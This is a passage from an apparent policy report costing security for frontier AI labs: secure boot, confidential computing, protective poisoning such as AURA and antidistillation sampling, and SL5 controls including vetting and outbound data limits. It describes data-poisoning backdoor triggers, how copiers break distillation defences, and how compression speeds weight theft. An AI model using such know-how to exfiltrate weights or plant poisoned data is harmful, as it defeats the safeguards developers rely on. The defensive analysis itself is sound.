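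*PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images the public uploaded to Binarly for checking, or about 8 per cent, contained an untrusted key. Some of these images came from servers, cash machines and voting machines. Owners with reason to worry were probably more likely to upload firmware, so the figure may not hold for computers in general. The paper also notes that the problem had had a public vulnerability number since 2016.

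Device makers had failed to replace a test key, and someone had then published it, so attackers did not need to break the cryptography. The repair work fell largely on the devices' owners, who had no part in the mistake. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, advised them to install new firmware from their suppliers and pointed them to a tool for replacing the key.

### BlackLotus and the limits of revocation

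The BlackLotus bootkit exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader to disable secure boot for the rest of the start-up process. It then added its own entries to the lists so that the machine would trust the bootkit's programs in future. According to the NSA, affected machines still showed secure boot as active and enforcing.

Even after the bootloader was fixed, attackers could keep using the old versions. Many devices lacked the memory for a deny list long enough to block them all. Patches and new checks in the bootloader eventually dealt with the threat. The BootHole vulnerability had already exposed the same shortage of memory on some older devices in 2020.

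BlackLotus exploited a programming error that better key handling would not have prevented. But the error remained dangerous after its discovery partly because revocation was difficult.

Some leaked keys can't be revoked. Intel Boot Guard keys that leaked years ago still leave devices vulnerable, according to Binarly (2025), because nobody can change the hash fused into the hardware. Fixing a key permanently keeps attackers from replacing it, but the owner can't replace it after a leak either.

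### What secure boot costs to run

Secure boot adds little or nothing to the price of an ordinary server, because ordinary servers already come with it. The NSA calls the technology mature and says it can run with little attention most of the time. Most owners accept the default settings, which allow whatever Microsoft and the computer maker trust.

A frontier laboratory has good reason to be stricter and allow only the few programs it needs. Its engineers must then decide what to trust, set up signing, test every combination of hardware and software, and build the attestation service. Most of this is a one-off cost.

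The laboratory has to manage keys for as long as it uses the machines, which means storing private keys, controlling who may sign, and replacing keys that expire or leak. NSA notes that a separate platform key for each device improves security, but the owner must then sign some changes for each device instead of once for all devices of the same model. A laboratory with thousands of servers would need to automate that work.

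Patching costs money even when nothing has gone wrong. In December 2025 the industry was still replacing signing certificates from 2011, which were close to expiry, with ones from 2023. A machine that doesn't get such an update may later block legitimate software or need manual repair. The NSA warns that manual repair can mean visiting each machine, which is expensive across a large fleet.

Researchers also lose some freedom over what code they run and how. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, all code must be tested and signed before it runs on systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and researchers can't write and run code interactively there. If a researcher waits a day for each of ten changes, the project may finish ten days later. The draft limits this slowdown by letting most experiments run elsewhere under looser rules.

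### Confidential computing on AI chips

Secure boot controls which programs a machine starts, but it does not hide the model from whoever runs the machine. Confidential computing hides the model by encrypting data in memory and on the connections between chips, and it releases the keys only after attestation succeeds. A laboratory that rents computers can use it to keep the cloud company's staff, or an intruder in the host system, from reading its weights.

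The encryption takes time, and measurements of how much differ widely.

| Test | Work measured | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, up to eight Nvidia B200 chips | Running models, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running models, standard software settings | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues, one Nvidia H100 | Running one model | 15–17% less output |
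| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, one Nvidia H100 | Swapping several models in and out of memory | 31–41% less output |

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain much of the variation. They ran the same work on the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and turning it on added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the chip. In a simulated model that sent 181 commands at each step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them together, it raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

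The larger penalty therefore comes mostly from software, and a laboratory with good engineers can avoid it. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they say Nvidia reports a similar result.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on an older chip in a rented cloud machine. Running confidentially cut output by about 15 and 17 per cent. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, measured against the slower, confidential run. These higher figures are the right ones for a budget, because they show how much extra capacity the owner must buy to restore the lost output. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

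*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest performance penalty because its tests repeatedly loaded different models onto one chip, and each load required more encryption and decryption. A laboratory that keeps one model loaded for days would lose much less performance.

The slowdown in training matters more to a laboratory in a race. If the 10 to 13 per cent applied to a ninety-day training run, the run would take roughly nine to twelve days longer. At the $300 million a month used earlier to value the owner's progress in the sabotage example, the delay would cost $90 million to $120 million. But Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, whereas a frontier run links thousands. They traced the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between chips, so it could well change at that scale.

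Confidential mode also disables the tools that engineers use to find slow code on the chip. This prevents the tools from leaking protected data, but it makes the software harder to improve.

None of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid did not test its security, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with secure boot switched off. Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps in current chips:

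- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's main processor, so the accelerator cannot protect itself if that processor fails to.
- Commercial suppliers do not promise protection against someone who physically attacks the chip. Data has to be unencrypted while the chip computes with it, which makes the computing cores an attractive target.
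- A compromised host could combine several authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible ways to deal with sequences of operations that leak. Chip firmware could approve whole sequences, as it does in a research design called Ascend-CC, or the laboratory could run only larger blocks of code that it has checked for leaks. The second option needs no help from the chip maker but gives the laboratory more work.

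New protections inside a chip take years to develop, and buyers have to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip. A laboratory that wants them in 2029 can't buy them as an upgrade in 2028 at any price. It can add software and procedures later, but not a root of trust that its existing chips lack.

### Anti-tamper measures in weapons

The US military has dealt with a similar problem since 1999, when the Department of Defense told its services to protect critical technology in weapons that an enemy might capture or a customer might take apart. Anti-tamper measures include encrypted software and coatings that make a chip hard to remove or dissect without damage. They are meant to delay copying rather than prevent it, so in the theft calculation they lengthen the time a thief needs to absorb the stolen technology.

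GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, has some of the few published prices:

| Programme | Cost | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to a receiver | Estimated $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost | None given |
| Programme awaiting extra funds | Estimated $56 million, or 10% of its budget | Waiting for money before starting |
| Programme with a modified contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a 6-month delay |
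| Protection of two technologies for export | Estimated $87 million, half of it for testing | Up to 5 years to apply |

GAO studied only six programmes closely, and most of the figures are estimates. They suggest 10 per cent as a reasonable first guess for a complex weapon, but they are not good enough for a more precise estimate. The $12.5 million contract started as a $35 million proposal, which the programme office cut by rejecting some of the techniques. A planner should ask for prices for several levels of protection, because the first quotation may include more than the programme needs.

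The delay caused by adding protection can matter more than the protection's price. Suppose anti-tamper work caused the whole six-month delay in GAO's third case, and the chance of losing the technology to a rival was 30 per cent. To make up for the delay, the protection would have to hold back a successful thief by at least twenty months, since 30 per cent of twenty is six. A programme that avoided the delay by planning the protection early would need a much smaller benefit to justify it.

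Officials told GAO that early planning was cheaper, and several of the programmes with large cost increases or delays had started late. The department had not collected costs across its programmes, so nobody could say how much cheaper. One coating made a weapon system malfunction, and a national laboratory's attempted fix melted key components. Another team discovered problems with its coating just before production because it had not coordinated with the system's other engineers.

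Managers also struggled to decide what to protect. One listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up to the earlier report, GAO found that four of the five programmes with relevant experience had difficulty judging how much protection was enough, and that managers still had no adequate models of risk or cost. Too little protection could force a programme to add more later, which would cost more and perhaps reduce performance.

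### Cost lines for the budget

The table shows what a planner needs to estimate, using the example of an invented laboratory that has 20,000 servers and spends $2 billion a year on computing.

| Cost line | When it arises | Basis of the example | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware features | At purchase | Already included in the price | $0 |
| Engineering and testing | Once, or again at a retrofit | Start-up rules, signing and attestation | $5 million |
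| Key management | Every year | Staff and signing hardware | $2 million |
| Patching and revocation | Every year | Four updates, each stopping a server for half an hour | $0.5 million |
| Failed updates | Every year | 0.5% of updates need a $500 visit | $0.2 million |
| Slower work | Every year | 300 engineers lose an hour a week at $200 an hour | $3 million |
| Confidential computing | Every year | 2% of computing | $40 million |

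Secure boot costs this laboratory $5 million at the start and $5.7 million a year afterwards, so a budget that covered only installation would miss most of the expense. Confidential computing costs seven times as much each year as running secure boot. If its overhead were 13 per cent instead of 2, it would cost $260 million a year. The laboratory should therefore measure the overhead on its own work before spending much time refining the other cost estimates.

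A budget also needs a reserve in case a key leaks. The reserve may be small if the laboratory can change the key remotely. If the manufacturer has fused the key into the hardware, the laboratory may have to replace the machines.

### Signs that a deployment is nominal

A company can truthfully report that it has secure boot and get very little protection from it. Much of NSA's guidance is about finding such cases. An auditor should look for these signs:

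- Machines are in setup, audit or permissive mode, none of which enforces the checks.
- The platform key, the key exchange keys or the allow list is missing. An empty deny list is not necessarily a fault.
- The machines contain test certificates, or certificates already known to be compromised.
- Certificates or hashes are in the wrong store, so that a program meant for the deny list, for example, is on the allow list.
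- Administrators assume that secure boot is on because the disk is encrypted or the machine has a security chip. Both can work without it.
- Nobody reads the attestation reports, or machines that fail still receive keys and work.
- Nobody can name the people who hold the signing keys or say when the company last replaced one.

BlackLotus showed that owners can't rely solely on a machine's own report of its status. They can test the revocation process by revoking a harmless signed program and timing how long it takes until every machine blocks it.

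## What protective poisoning costs and stops

A thief who gets past secure boot and the other hardware checks has a working copy of whatever they stole. Protective poisoning makes that copy less useful because the owner has mixed false content into the data, model outputs or designs.

Anything a thief builds on a falsified item may fail, and once the thief suspects that some items are false, it has to check the true ones as well. Suppose a rival steals 1,000 technical documents, 20 of which the owner has falsified. If an engineer needs two weeks to check a document, checking them all takes 2,000 engineer-weeks, or about forty engineers for a year. This is an upper limit, because a sensible thief would check only the documents it wanted to use. In the theft calculation, checking time adds to the months the thief needs to absorb what it stole.

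### How it differs from data poisoning

In protective poisoning, the owner corrupts its own assets and knows which parts are false, unlike in data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts someone else's model. This harms only those who take the asset, unless the owner makes a mistake.

Protective poisoning and poisoning attacks are easy to confuse because they share techniques. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, treats altering a model's outputs to frustrate copiers as a generalisation of data poisoning. But evidence about attacks doesn't easily transfer to protection. The 250 documents in the Anthropic experiment planted a hidden trigger, whereas an owner usually wants the thief's copy to work badly all the time.

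### False facts that a secret key removes

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "*Titanic*, directed by, James Cameron". Companies connect these graphs to language models, which look up relevant facts before answering. A drug company's graph of compounds, genes and diseases may contain years of research.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, propose a method called AURA, which mixes false facts into the graph and lets the owner filter them out with a secret key:

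1. A program looks for the smallest set of entries that touches every link in the graph, so that false facts attached to those entries can affect any query.
2. The program generates false candidates. A model trained to predict missing links suggests plausible wrong ones, such as Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. A language model invents whole entries, such as a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*, and the program gives each the same links as a real entry.
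3. For each chosen entry, the program keeps the candidate that most changes a language model's answers to test questions.
4. Every entry and link, true or false, gets an encrypted tag. The owner's system decrypts the tags on whatever it looks up and discards the false items before the language model reads them.

Wang, Lv and colleagues tested AURA on four graphs with four language models. The thief's system gave wrong answers to 94 to 96 per cent of the questions that it would have answered correctly with the clean graph. But on one graph, 57 per cent of the wrong answers contained the correct fact alongside a false one, 25 per cent were entirely wrong, and the rest were refusals to answer. For example, the thief's system gave the genre of the film *Addicted* as thriller, drama and comedy, of which only comedy was false. A thief who can narrow down a short list of answers loses less than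 the main result suggests.

Authorised users got the same answers as before in every test. Their queries took 1 to 14 per cent longer, mainly because the system had a larger graph to search. One graph of 134,741 true facts received 252,145 false ones, so almost two-thirds of a stolen copy would be false, although the paper describes the number of additions as small.

The false facts were hard to remove automatically. Standard anomaly detectors caught at most 5.5 per cent of them. The strongest cleaning method removed 19.8 per cent, which reduced the share of spoiled answers from 94.7 to 82.3 per cent. This test favoured the thief, because the cleaning model was trained on the original graph, which a real thief wouldn't have. None of the tests used human experts or compared the facts with outside sources.

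Wang, Lv and colleagues assume that the thief has no team of experts, since a thief with one could build its own graph. This is the weakest part of their case, because checking a fact is often much cheaper than discovering it. They cite an estimate that Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, cost $5.71 per fact. At that price, rebuilding the 134,741 true facts would cost about $770,000. A thief would have to check all 386,886 facts in the poisoned graph, which would be cheaper than rebuilding if each check cost less than about $2, or a third of the cost of discovery. Checking who directed a film costs far less than that, but checking a claim about a drug may require a new experiment and cost nearly as much as the original discovery.

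AURA also depends on keeping the key away from the data, because a thief who takes both can clean the graph as easily as the owner. The encryption must also be randomised. Otherwise all the true items would have one tag and all the false items another, and a thief could separate them without the key. An employee with ordinary access receives clean answers, so he could rebuild the graph by asking enough questions. Wang, Lv and colleagues rely on monitoring and query limits to prevent this.

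### Outputs that make poor training data

If a company that sells access to a model poisons the model's outputs, every customer receives the poisoned outputs. The company can't give its honest customers a key to remove the poison, because a rival that distils the model is a customer too.

Language models write by choosing one token after another according to a set of probabilities. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, shift these choices towards tokens that would make bad training data. They don't know what model the copier will train, so they use a small stand-in. They then make a second version of the stand-in, with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. Each possible token gets a score:

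> Score = (log-probability in the owner's model ÷ temperature) + λ × (log-probability in the worse stand-in − log-probability in the original stand-in) ÷ ε

The owner's model is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores. Temperature sets how random the choice is, as usual, ε is the size of the change to the stand-in, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. The method works because of a mathematical symmetry. If making a model slightly worse makes a token more likely, training the model to produce that token tends to make it slightly worse.

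With this method, the owner's model could still answer 70 per cent of the test problems correctly, while distilling from its outputs left the copier's model worse than not distilling. When Savani and colleagues simply made the outputs more random, they got the same effect only once the owner's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent.

Customers would notice the change even at 70 per cent accuracy. In one example, the model correctly works out a painter's monthly sales, but its reasoning repeats the word "fiber" and includes an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations. A customer who read that reasoning to check the answer would have reason to doubt it.

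In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these drawbacks with a method called CALA. They train a small addition to the owner's model in advance, so the owner doesn't have to run a stand-in for every token. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds with no protection, 31.5 seconds with CALA and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling. Judging by the figures, antidistillation sampling took so long partly because its answers were about twice the normal length.

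The table shows results on school mathematics problems. For the last column, the copier first discarded the 20 per cent of outputs to which its own base model assigned the lowest probability.

| Method | Owner's accuracy | Copier's accuracy | Copier's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling, weak | 89.7% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| CALA, weak | 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 78.9% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
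| CALA, medium | 79.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 64.8% | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| CALA, strong | 65.1% | 34.2% | 44.6% |

CALA does better before filtering, but a simple filter removes its advantage at the medium and strong settings. Its outputs read more fluently than antidistillation sampling's, though only 36 of 50 solutions had fully valid reasoning in a blind check.

### How copiers get round altered outputs

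Researchers first tested these methods against a copier who trains on whatever they receive. Real copiers have other options, several of which take little effort. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that deleting repeated passages from the outputs of antidistillation sampling was enough to raise the copier's accuracy significantly. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that copiers who adapt to the protection get roughly 50 per cent higher accuracy than those who don't.

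*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for altered outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and is trained to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. AI companies commonly use it after distillation, but earlier tests had left it out. The study used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the accuracy of the owner's model by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level. The copier's model was worse after distillation in each case. After reinforcement learning, however, the copies from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a copy trained on clean outputs, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

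At the strongest setting the damage lasted, but the owner's model was too poor to sell. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a company to accept. They tested only small models on mathematics, where a program can check each answer. The poisoning might last longer in areas such as legal advice or long-range planning, where a copier can't check answers so easily, but nobody has shown this.

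Companies already use some related measures. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, contained a mechanism that inserts fake tool definitions into some sessions. They also warn that a company or regulator may rely on such a measure without knowing which copiers it would stop, and so neglect better ones.

### Planted designs in the Farewell operation

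In the early 1980s the United States supplied flawed technology to Soviet spies. Gus Weiss, the White House adviser who proposed the operation, described it in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in a CIA journal. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell, had given France thousands of pages on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology, including lists of what the Soviets still wanted.

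In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States provide altered versions of the items on the lists, which would look genuine on arrival and fail later. American companies helped prepare them. According to Weiss, flawed chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

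Weiss believed that the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything else their spies had collected. This is the strongest argument for planted designs, since the thief has to check what it stole whether or not it finds the false items. The Americans also didn't have to guess what to falsify, because Vetrov's documents showed them what the Soviets were looking for. Few owners can expect to have that information.

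The most famous story about the operation is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that altered control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. A former KGB officer from the region denied Reed's story and blamed poor construction for the one pipeline blast he remembered from that year. Planners should give the explosion no weight when estimating what planted designs can achieve.

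The rest of Weiss's account is more plausible, but he proposed the operation himself and gives no figures for its cost or the delays it caused. He also says that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design. The shuttle's only spaceflight, in 1988, succeeded, so if he is right, the Soviets were still able to fly a rejected design.

### The cost account

The costs differ a good deal between the three forms.

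| Cost | Keyed false facts | Altered outputs | Planted designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for legitimate users | Same answers, slightly slower | Wrong answers and garbled reasoning | No loss if kept apart from real work |
| Keys and records | A key and a clean backup | None | A secret register of false items |
| Contamination of own work | Tools that skip the filter read false facts | The owner may train on its own altered outputs | Engineers may build from a false design |
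| Legal and reputational exposure | Harm to people who rely on the thief's product | Customers who paid for worse answers | Injuries from planned failures |
| Renewal | New false facts as the data changes | Changes whenever copiers learn to filter | New designs once the thief sees a pattern |

An owner who loses the key to a poisoned database is in the same position as a thief. The owner therefore needs a clean backup, which is also worth stealing and must be kept offline or somewhere much safer than the database. The device makers who never replaced their firmware supplier's test key show how easily firms neglect this kind of work. Planted designs need a register instead of a key, and the owner must keep it secret from most staff. If the few people who know about the register leave, their successors may treat the false designs as real.

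Harm to outsiders is harder to estimate. A thief that uses a poisoned drug database may give patients the wrong treatment, and a turbine designed to fail may injure people working near it. A government can decide to accept that risk, as the United States did in the Farewell operation. A company could face lawsuits or prosecution, and would have to explain to its customers why it keeps dangerous falsehoods in its files. False items that only waste the thief's time carry much less of this risk.

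Altered outputs cost the most because every customer bears part of the loss. Suppose the firm that earns $300 million a month from a model, and values a month of lead at $100 million, spends $500 million a year running the model. CALA takes 22 per cent longer to produce a batch of answers, which would add $110 million a year. If worse answers also drove away customers who provide 5 per cent of its earnings, the firm would lose another $180 million. To justify the $290 million, CALA would have to hold copiers back by about three months each year.

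Antidistillation sampling would cost about $1.2 billion in extra computing alone. To justify this, it would have to delay copiers by twelve months, which is longer than IAPS's estimate of the entire gap between China and the US frontier. Neither method looks worth buying for a general-purpose model, especially if reinforcement learning lets copiers recover most of what they lost.

Keyed false facts have a much lower break-even cost. If a database has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, and checking it would delay the thief by two months, the same firm should pay up to $20 million for the protection. For an internal database, the slower queries and key management would probably cost less than that.

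### When it pays

Protective poisoning is worth considering when the owner can easily tell true from false and the thief can't. AURA gives the owner a key for this, and the Farewell operation kept the altered products separate from the real ones. Altered outputs don't meet the owner's condition, because the owner can't remove the poison for honest customers. Where a program can check the answers, the thief can also easily tell which ones are false.

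The more skilled a thief is, the more easily it can verify what it steals. Skilled engineers who know the field will notice when a design makes no sense or a result contradicts their own. The East German evidence suggests that strong followers have the most to gain from theft, and they also find it easiest to check what they steal. Protective poisoning is therefore likely to work best against the thieves with the least to gain.

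Model weights are a poor candidate for poisoning because a thief can test the stolen model on standard benchmarks and, if the model is on sale, compare its answers with those of the real service. A small amount of further training may also repair deliberate damage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size and then retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much data as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent. This evidence is indirect because the damage from compression isn't designed to resist repair.

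An owner could instead plant a hidden flaw that benchmarks would miss, but its own customers would then have the same flawed model. It could avoid that by leaving a separate decoy model for thieves to find, but a convincing decoy would have to perform well on benchmarks, so the thief would still get a capable model. Brown and colleagues prefer forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that help show where a stolen copy came from. They are cheap and don't make the model much worse, but they are of little use if the thief runs the model privately.

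Design data is a better candidate for poisoning, because often the only way to check a design is to build it. The same is true of some research results. If a laboratory falsely records that a method works only in very large training runs, a thief may have to pay for such a run to check. Writing the false note might take the laboratory a few days.

The owner's researchers read the same notes. If they know which ones are false, an insider can tell the thief, and if they don't, they may waste a training run themselves. Planted designs therefore suit archives and decoy systems that few employees use, but are a poor fit for the working documents an insider like Linwei Ding would take.

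## What secure facilities, staff vetting and secrecy cost

To stop an insider like Linwei Ding, a laboratory has to control whom it hires, what each person can see and what can leave the building. These controls slow the work, and the delay usually costs more than the guards, shielded rooms and background checks.

### Estimating the cost of slower work

The slowdown cost is the number of months a protection adds to the owner's work, multiplied by the value of a month's progress. A planner can estimate the months by listing the ways the protection delays work. The table does this for a hypothetical laboratory that moves a twelve-month project to strict security.

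| Source of delay | Assumption | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded people | A tenth of the researchers fail vetting or leave, which cuts output by 5% | 0.6 |
| Code review and signing | The project waits two days for each of 15 changes | 1.0 |
| Compartments | Teams repeat 4% of their work because they can't see each other's results | 0.5 |
| Data screening | The last batch of training data arrives two weeks late | 0.5 |
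| Training at one site | The main training run takes 15 days longer | 0.5 |

The project loses 3.1 months. At the earlier value of $300 million for each month of the owner's progress, this delay costs $930 million. If the building work, guards and vetting cost another $100 million, slower work accounts for about nine-tenths of the total.

Some of these delays may overlap, since data can be in screening while engineers wait for a signature, and a delay matters only if it makes the whole project finish later. Adding up the delays also misses the ideas researchers would have had if they had been allowed to talk to each other, which nobody records. Brundage points out that compartmentalization puts fewer "eyeballs" on each problem.

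The estimate in the first row is the least certain. It depends on the assumption that the remaining researchers take over the most urgent work, so that losing a tenth of them reduces output by only a twentieth. If the people who leave are the few who understand the training system, the loss could be several times larger. A laboratory can replace some of these guesses with measurements by putting one team under the strict rules for three months and comparing how long its experiments take, from proposal to result, before and after the rules take effect.

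### What SL3 requires

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency, and aimed them at 31 lines of attack that it considers highly feasible. It designed the controls so an organisation could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months.

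Frontier companies are already at about this level and would mostly need to fill gaps, while a smaller laboratory might have to adopt most of the measures on the list. Either should be able to bear the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar level for protecting know-how that includes formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. They think a company could probably reach it without changing its basic structure.

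### What SL5 requires

SL5 changes how a laboratory works. Thiergart and colleagues would put the development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Within that network, the weights would stay in enclaves, each in a single building and running only systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware would limit how much data can leave an enclave each second, so even an undetected intruder would take too long to copy the weights.

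Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 100 kilobytes a second. A thief using the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy them. At four bytes a token, the same limit allows about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. If the thief could first compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, he would need only two weeks. To get back to 230 days, the laboratory would have to tighten the limit until it supported only about 30 agents.

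A laboratory that wants thousands of agents doing research would find this very restrictive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data over the connection, such as removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The most capable model could also write only high-level plans, which weaker models outside would carry out.

The enclaves also make it harder to train one model across several sites. Developers who do this normally exchange updates over a network throughout the run, but the enclaves must not be directly connected to each other, and any transfer above the limit must be made on encrypted drives. The draft's only example of an alternative, described as speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day by physical delivery.

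If that doesn't work, the laboratory has to fit each run into one building. Suppose its largest site holds 60 per cent of the chips it would have used. A 90-day run would then take 150 days, and the two extra months would cost $600 million, far more than the half-month in the table. The laboratory could use the other chips for other work, which would recover part of the loss. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

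### Vetted staff and closed rooms

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those at the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. The company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the most sensitive jobs.

Anyone below the highest level, including a repair technician, needs an escort for the whole time they are in the secure rooms, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The rooms follow the construction rules for US intelligence facilities, so they have shielding against radio signals and normally no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and video calls are forbidden, so a researcher must leave the room to consult a colleague who is at home.

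When companies vet staff, they can use only sources legally open to them, and Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help to vet well enough for the threat SL5 assumes. Their draft also leaves open how to vet non-US citizens to the same standard, and how far companies could monitor staff under California and Illinois privacy law.

These gaps could make the losses from vetting much larger. Brundage says requiring a security clearance for everyone at the frontier companies isn't viable, because so many of the critical people are not citizens. A company that excluded everyone it couldn't vet would lose far more than the 0.6 months in the table.

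### Screening training data

The SL5 draft uses screening as the main protection against sabotage through poisoned data. All data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors look for poisoned examples, hidden instructions and similar attacks. The laboratory quarantines whatever they flag, and people review all of it or a sample.

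The staff time needed to screen documents depends largely on the false-alarm rate. If a laboratory screens a billion documents and the detectors wrongly flag 0.1 per cent, reviewers have a million documents to read. At two minutes each, that is about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the laboratory would need about 170 people and would probably check only a sample.

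Screening training data would give limited protection. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. If an attacker planted 2,500 malicious documents, a filter that caught 90 per cent of them would still let through 250, as many as the Anthropic experiment needed. Publishing ten times as many web pages costs an attacker very little. Screening stops clumsy attacks and leaves a record of where the data came from, but a planner should not assume that it greatly reduces the chance that a capable state will succeed in poisoning the data.

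### What to buy years ahead

The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. They can do this only if they already have whatever takes longer than six months to obtain. The draft lists construction, hardware and organisational skills as the slow items. It doesn't give a date for each control, but the controls' dependencies suggest a rough order.

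| Item | When to commit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | Years ahead | Walls, power and cabling are hard to change later |
| Accelerators with the required security features | Years ahead | Makers have to design them in |
| A vetting programme and vetted staff | Years ahead | The company has to build the skills and screen people |
| Research on detecting poisoned data | Now | Current methods are inadequate |
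| Encryption devices for links between sites | Closer to the switch | The laboratory can install them at the edge of each site |
| Limits on outbound data, signing rules, approval by two people | In the last months | They are mostly settings and procedures, if the network was designed for them |

Laboratories can rehearse the items in the last row on a small system, which would also show how much they slow work.

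Building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a laboratory's head of security, argues that if a company waits until security is critical, its engineers will have to use whatever solution it can put together quickly, and their productivity will suffer more than if it had started earlier.

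Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developing security tools in advance doesn't itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to deploy them until they are needed. The slowdown begins only when the laboratory switches the controls on. Until then, it pays only for construction, equipment and staff.

Buying early risks buying the wrong thing, because the SL5 draft is only version 0.1 and leaves open how much shielding the racks need and how far apart the enclaves must be. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, offers only basic recommendations. But waiting for a settled standard is also risky. On the current path, SL5 will probably not be achieved before AI research is automated, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

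### Secure data centres for running models

RAND proposes a more limited kind of SL5 facility, the secure inference data centre, which would run trained models but not train them. It would strictly divide its systems into separate parts and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, for some connections. Designers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended.

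These facilities avoid much of the slowdown in research because no research happens inside them. But they are less flexible, because connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people can get in. An operator that normally updates its software every week would have to stop. Customers who expect the latest model and live connections to other services would be badly served.

RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that builders could start today with proven technology. The facilities suit a government agency that wants to run one model reliably for a long time. They could also hold a model that a developer decides, after training, is too dangerous to leave on ordinary servers, and Nevo proposes small prototypes partly for that purpose. The facilities would not protect the model's weights during training.

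### Published prices

Nobody appears to have published an itemised estimate of what SL5 would cost. The draft standard gives no prices. Nevo says full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips and buildings that any large data centre needs. A laboratory therefore can't use the figure to work out how much extra it would pay for SL5.

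The nearest official figures for lower levels of protection come from CMMC, the US rule that requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive unclassified information. In the final 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated that an outside assessment at level 2 would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. These estimates exclude the cost of the protections themselves, because contractors were already supposed to have them.

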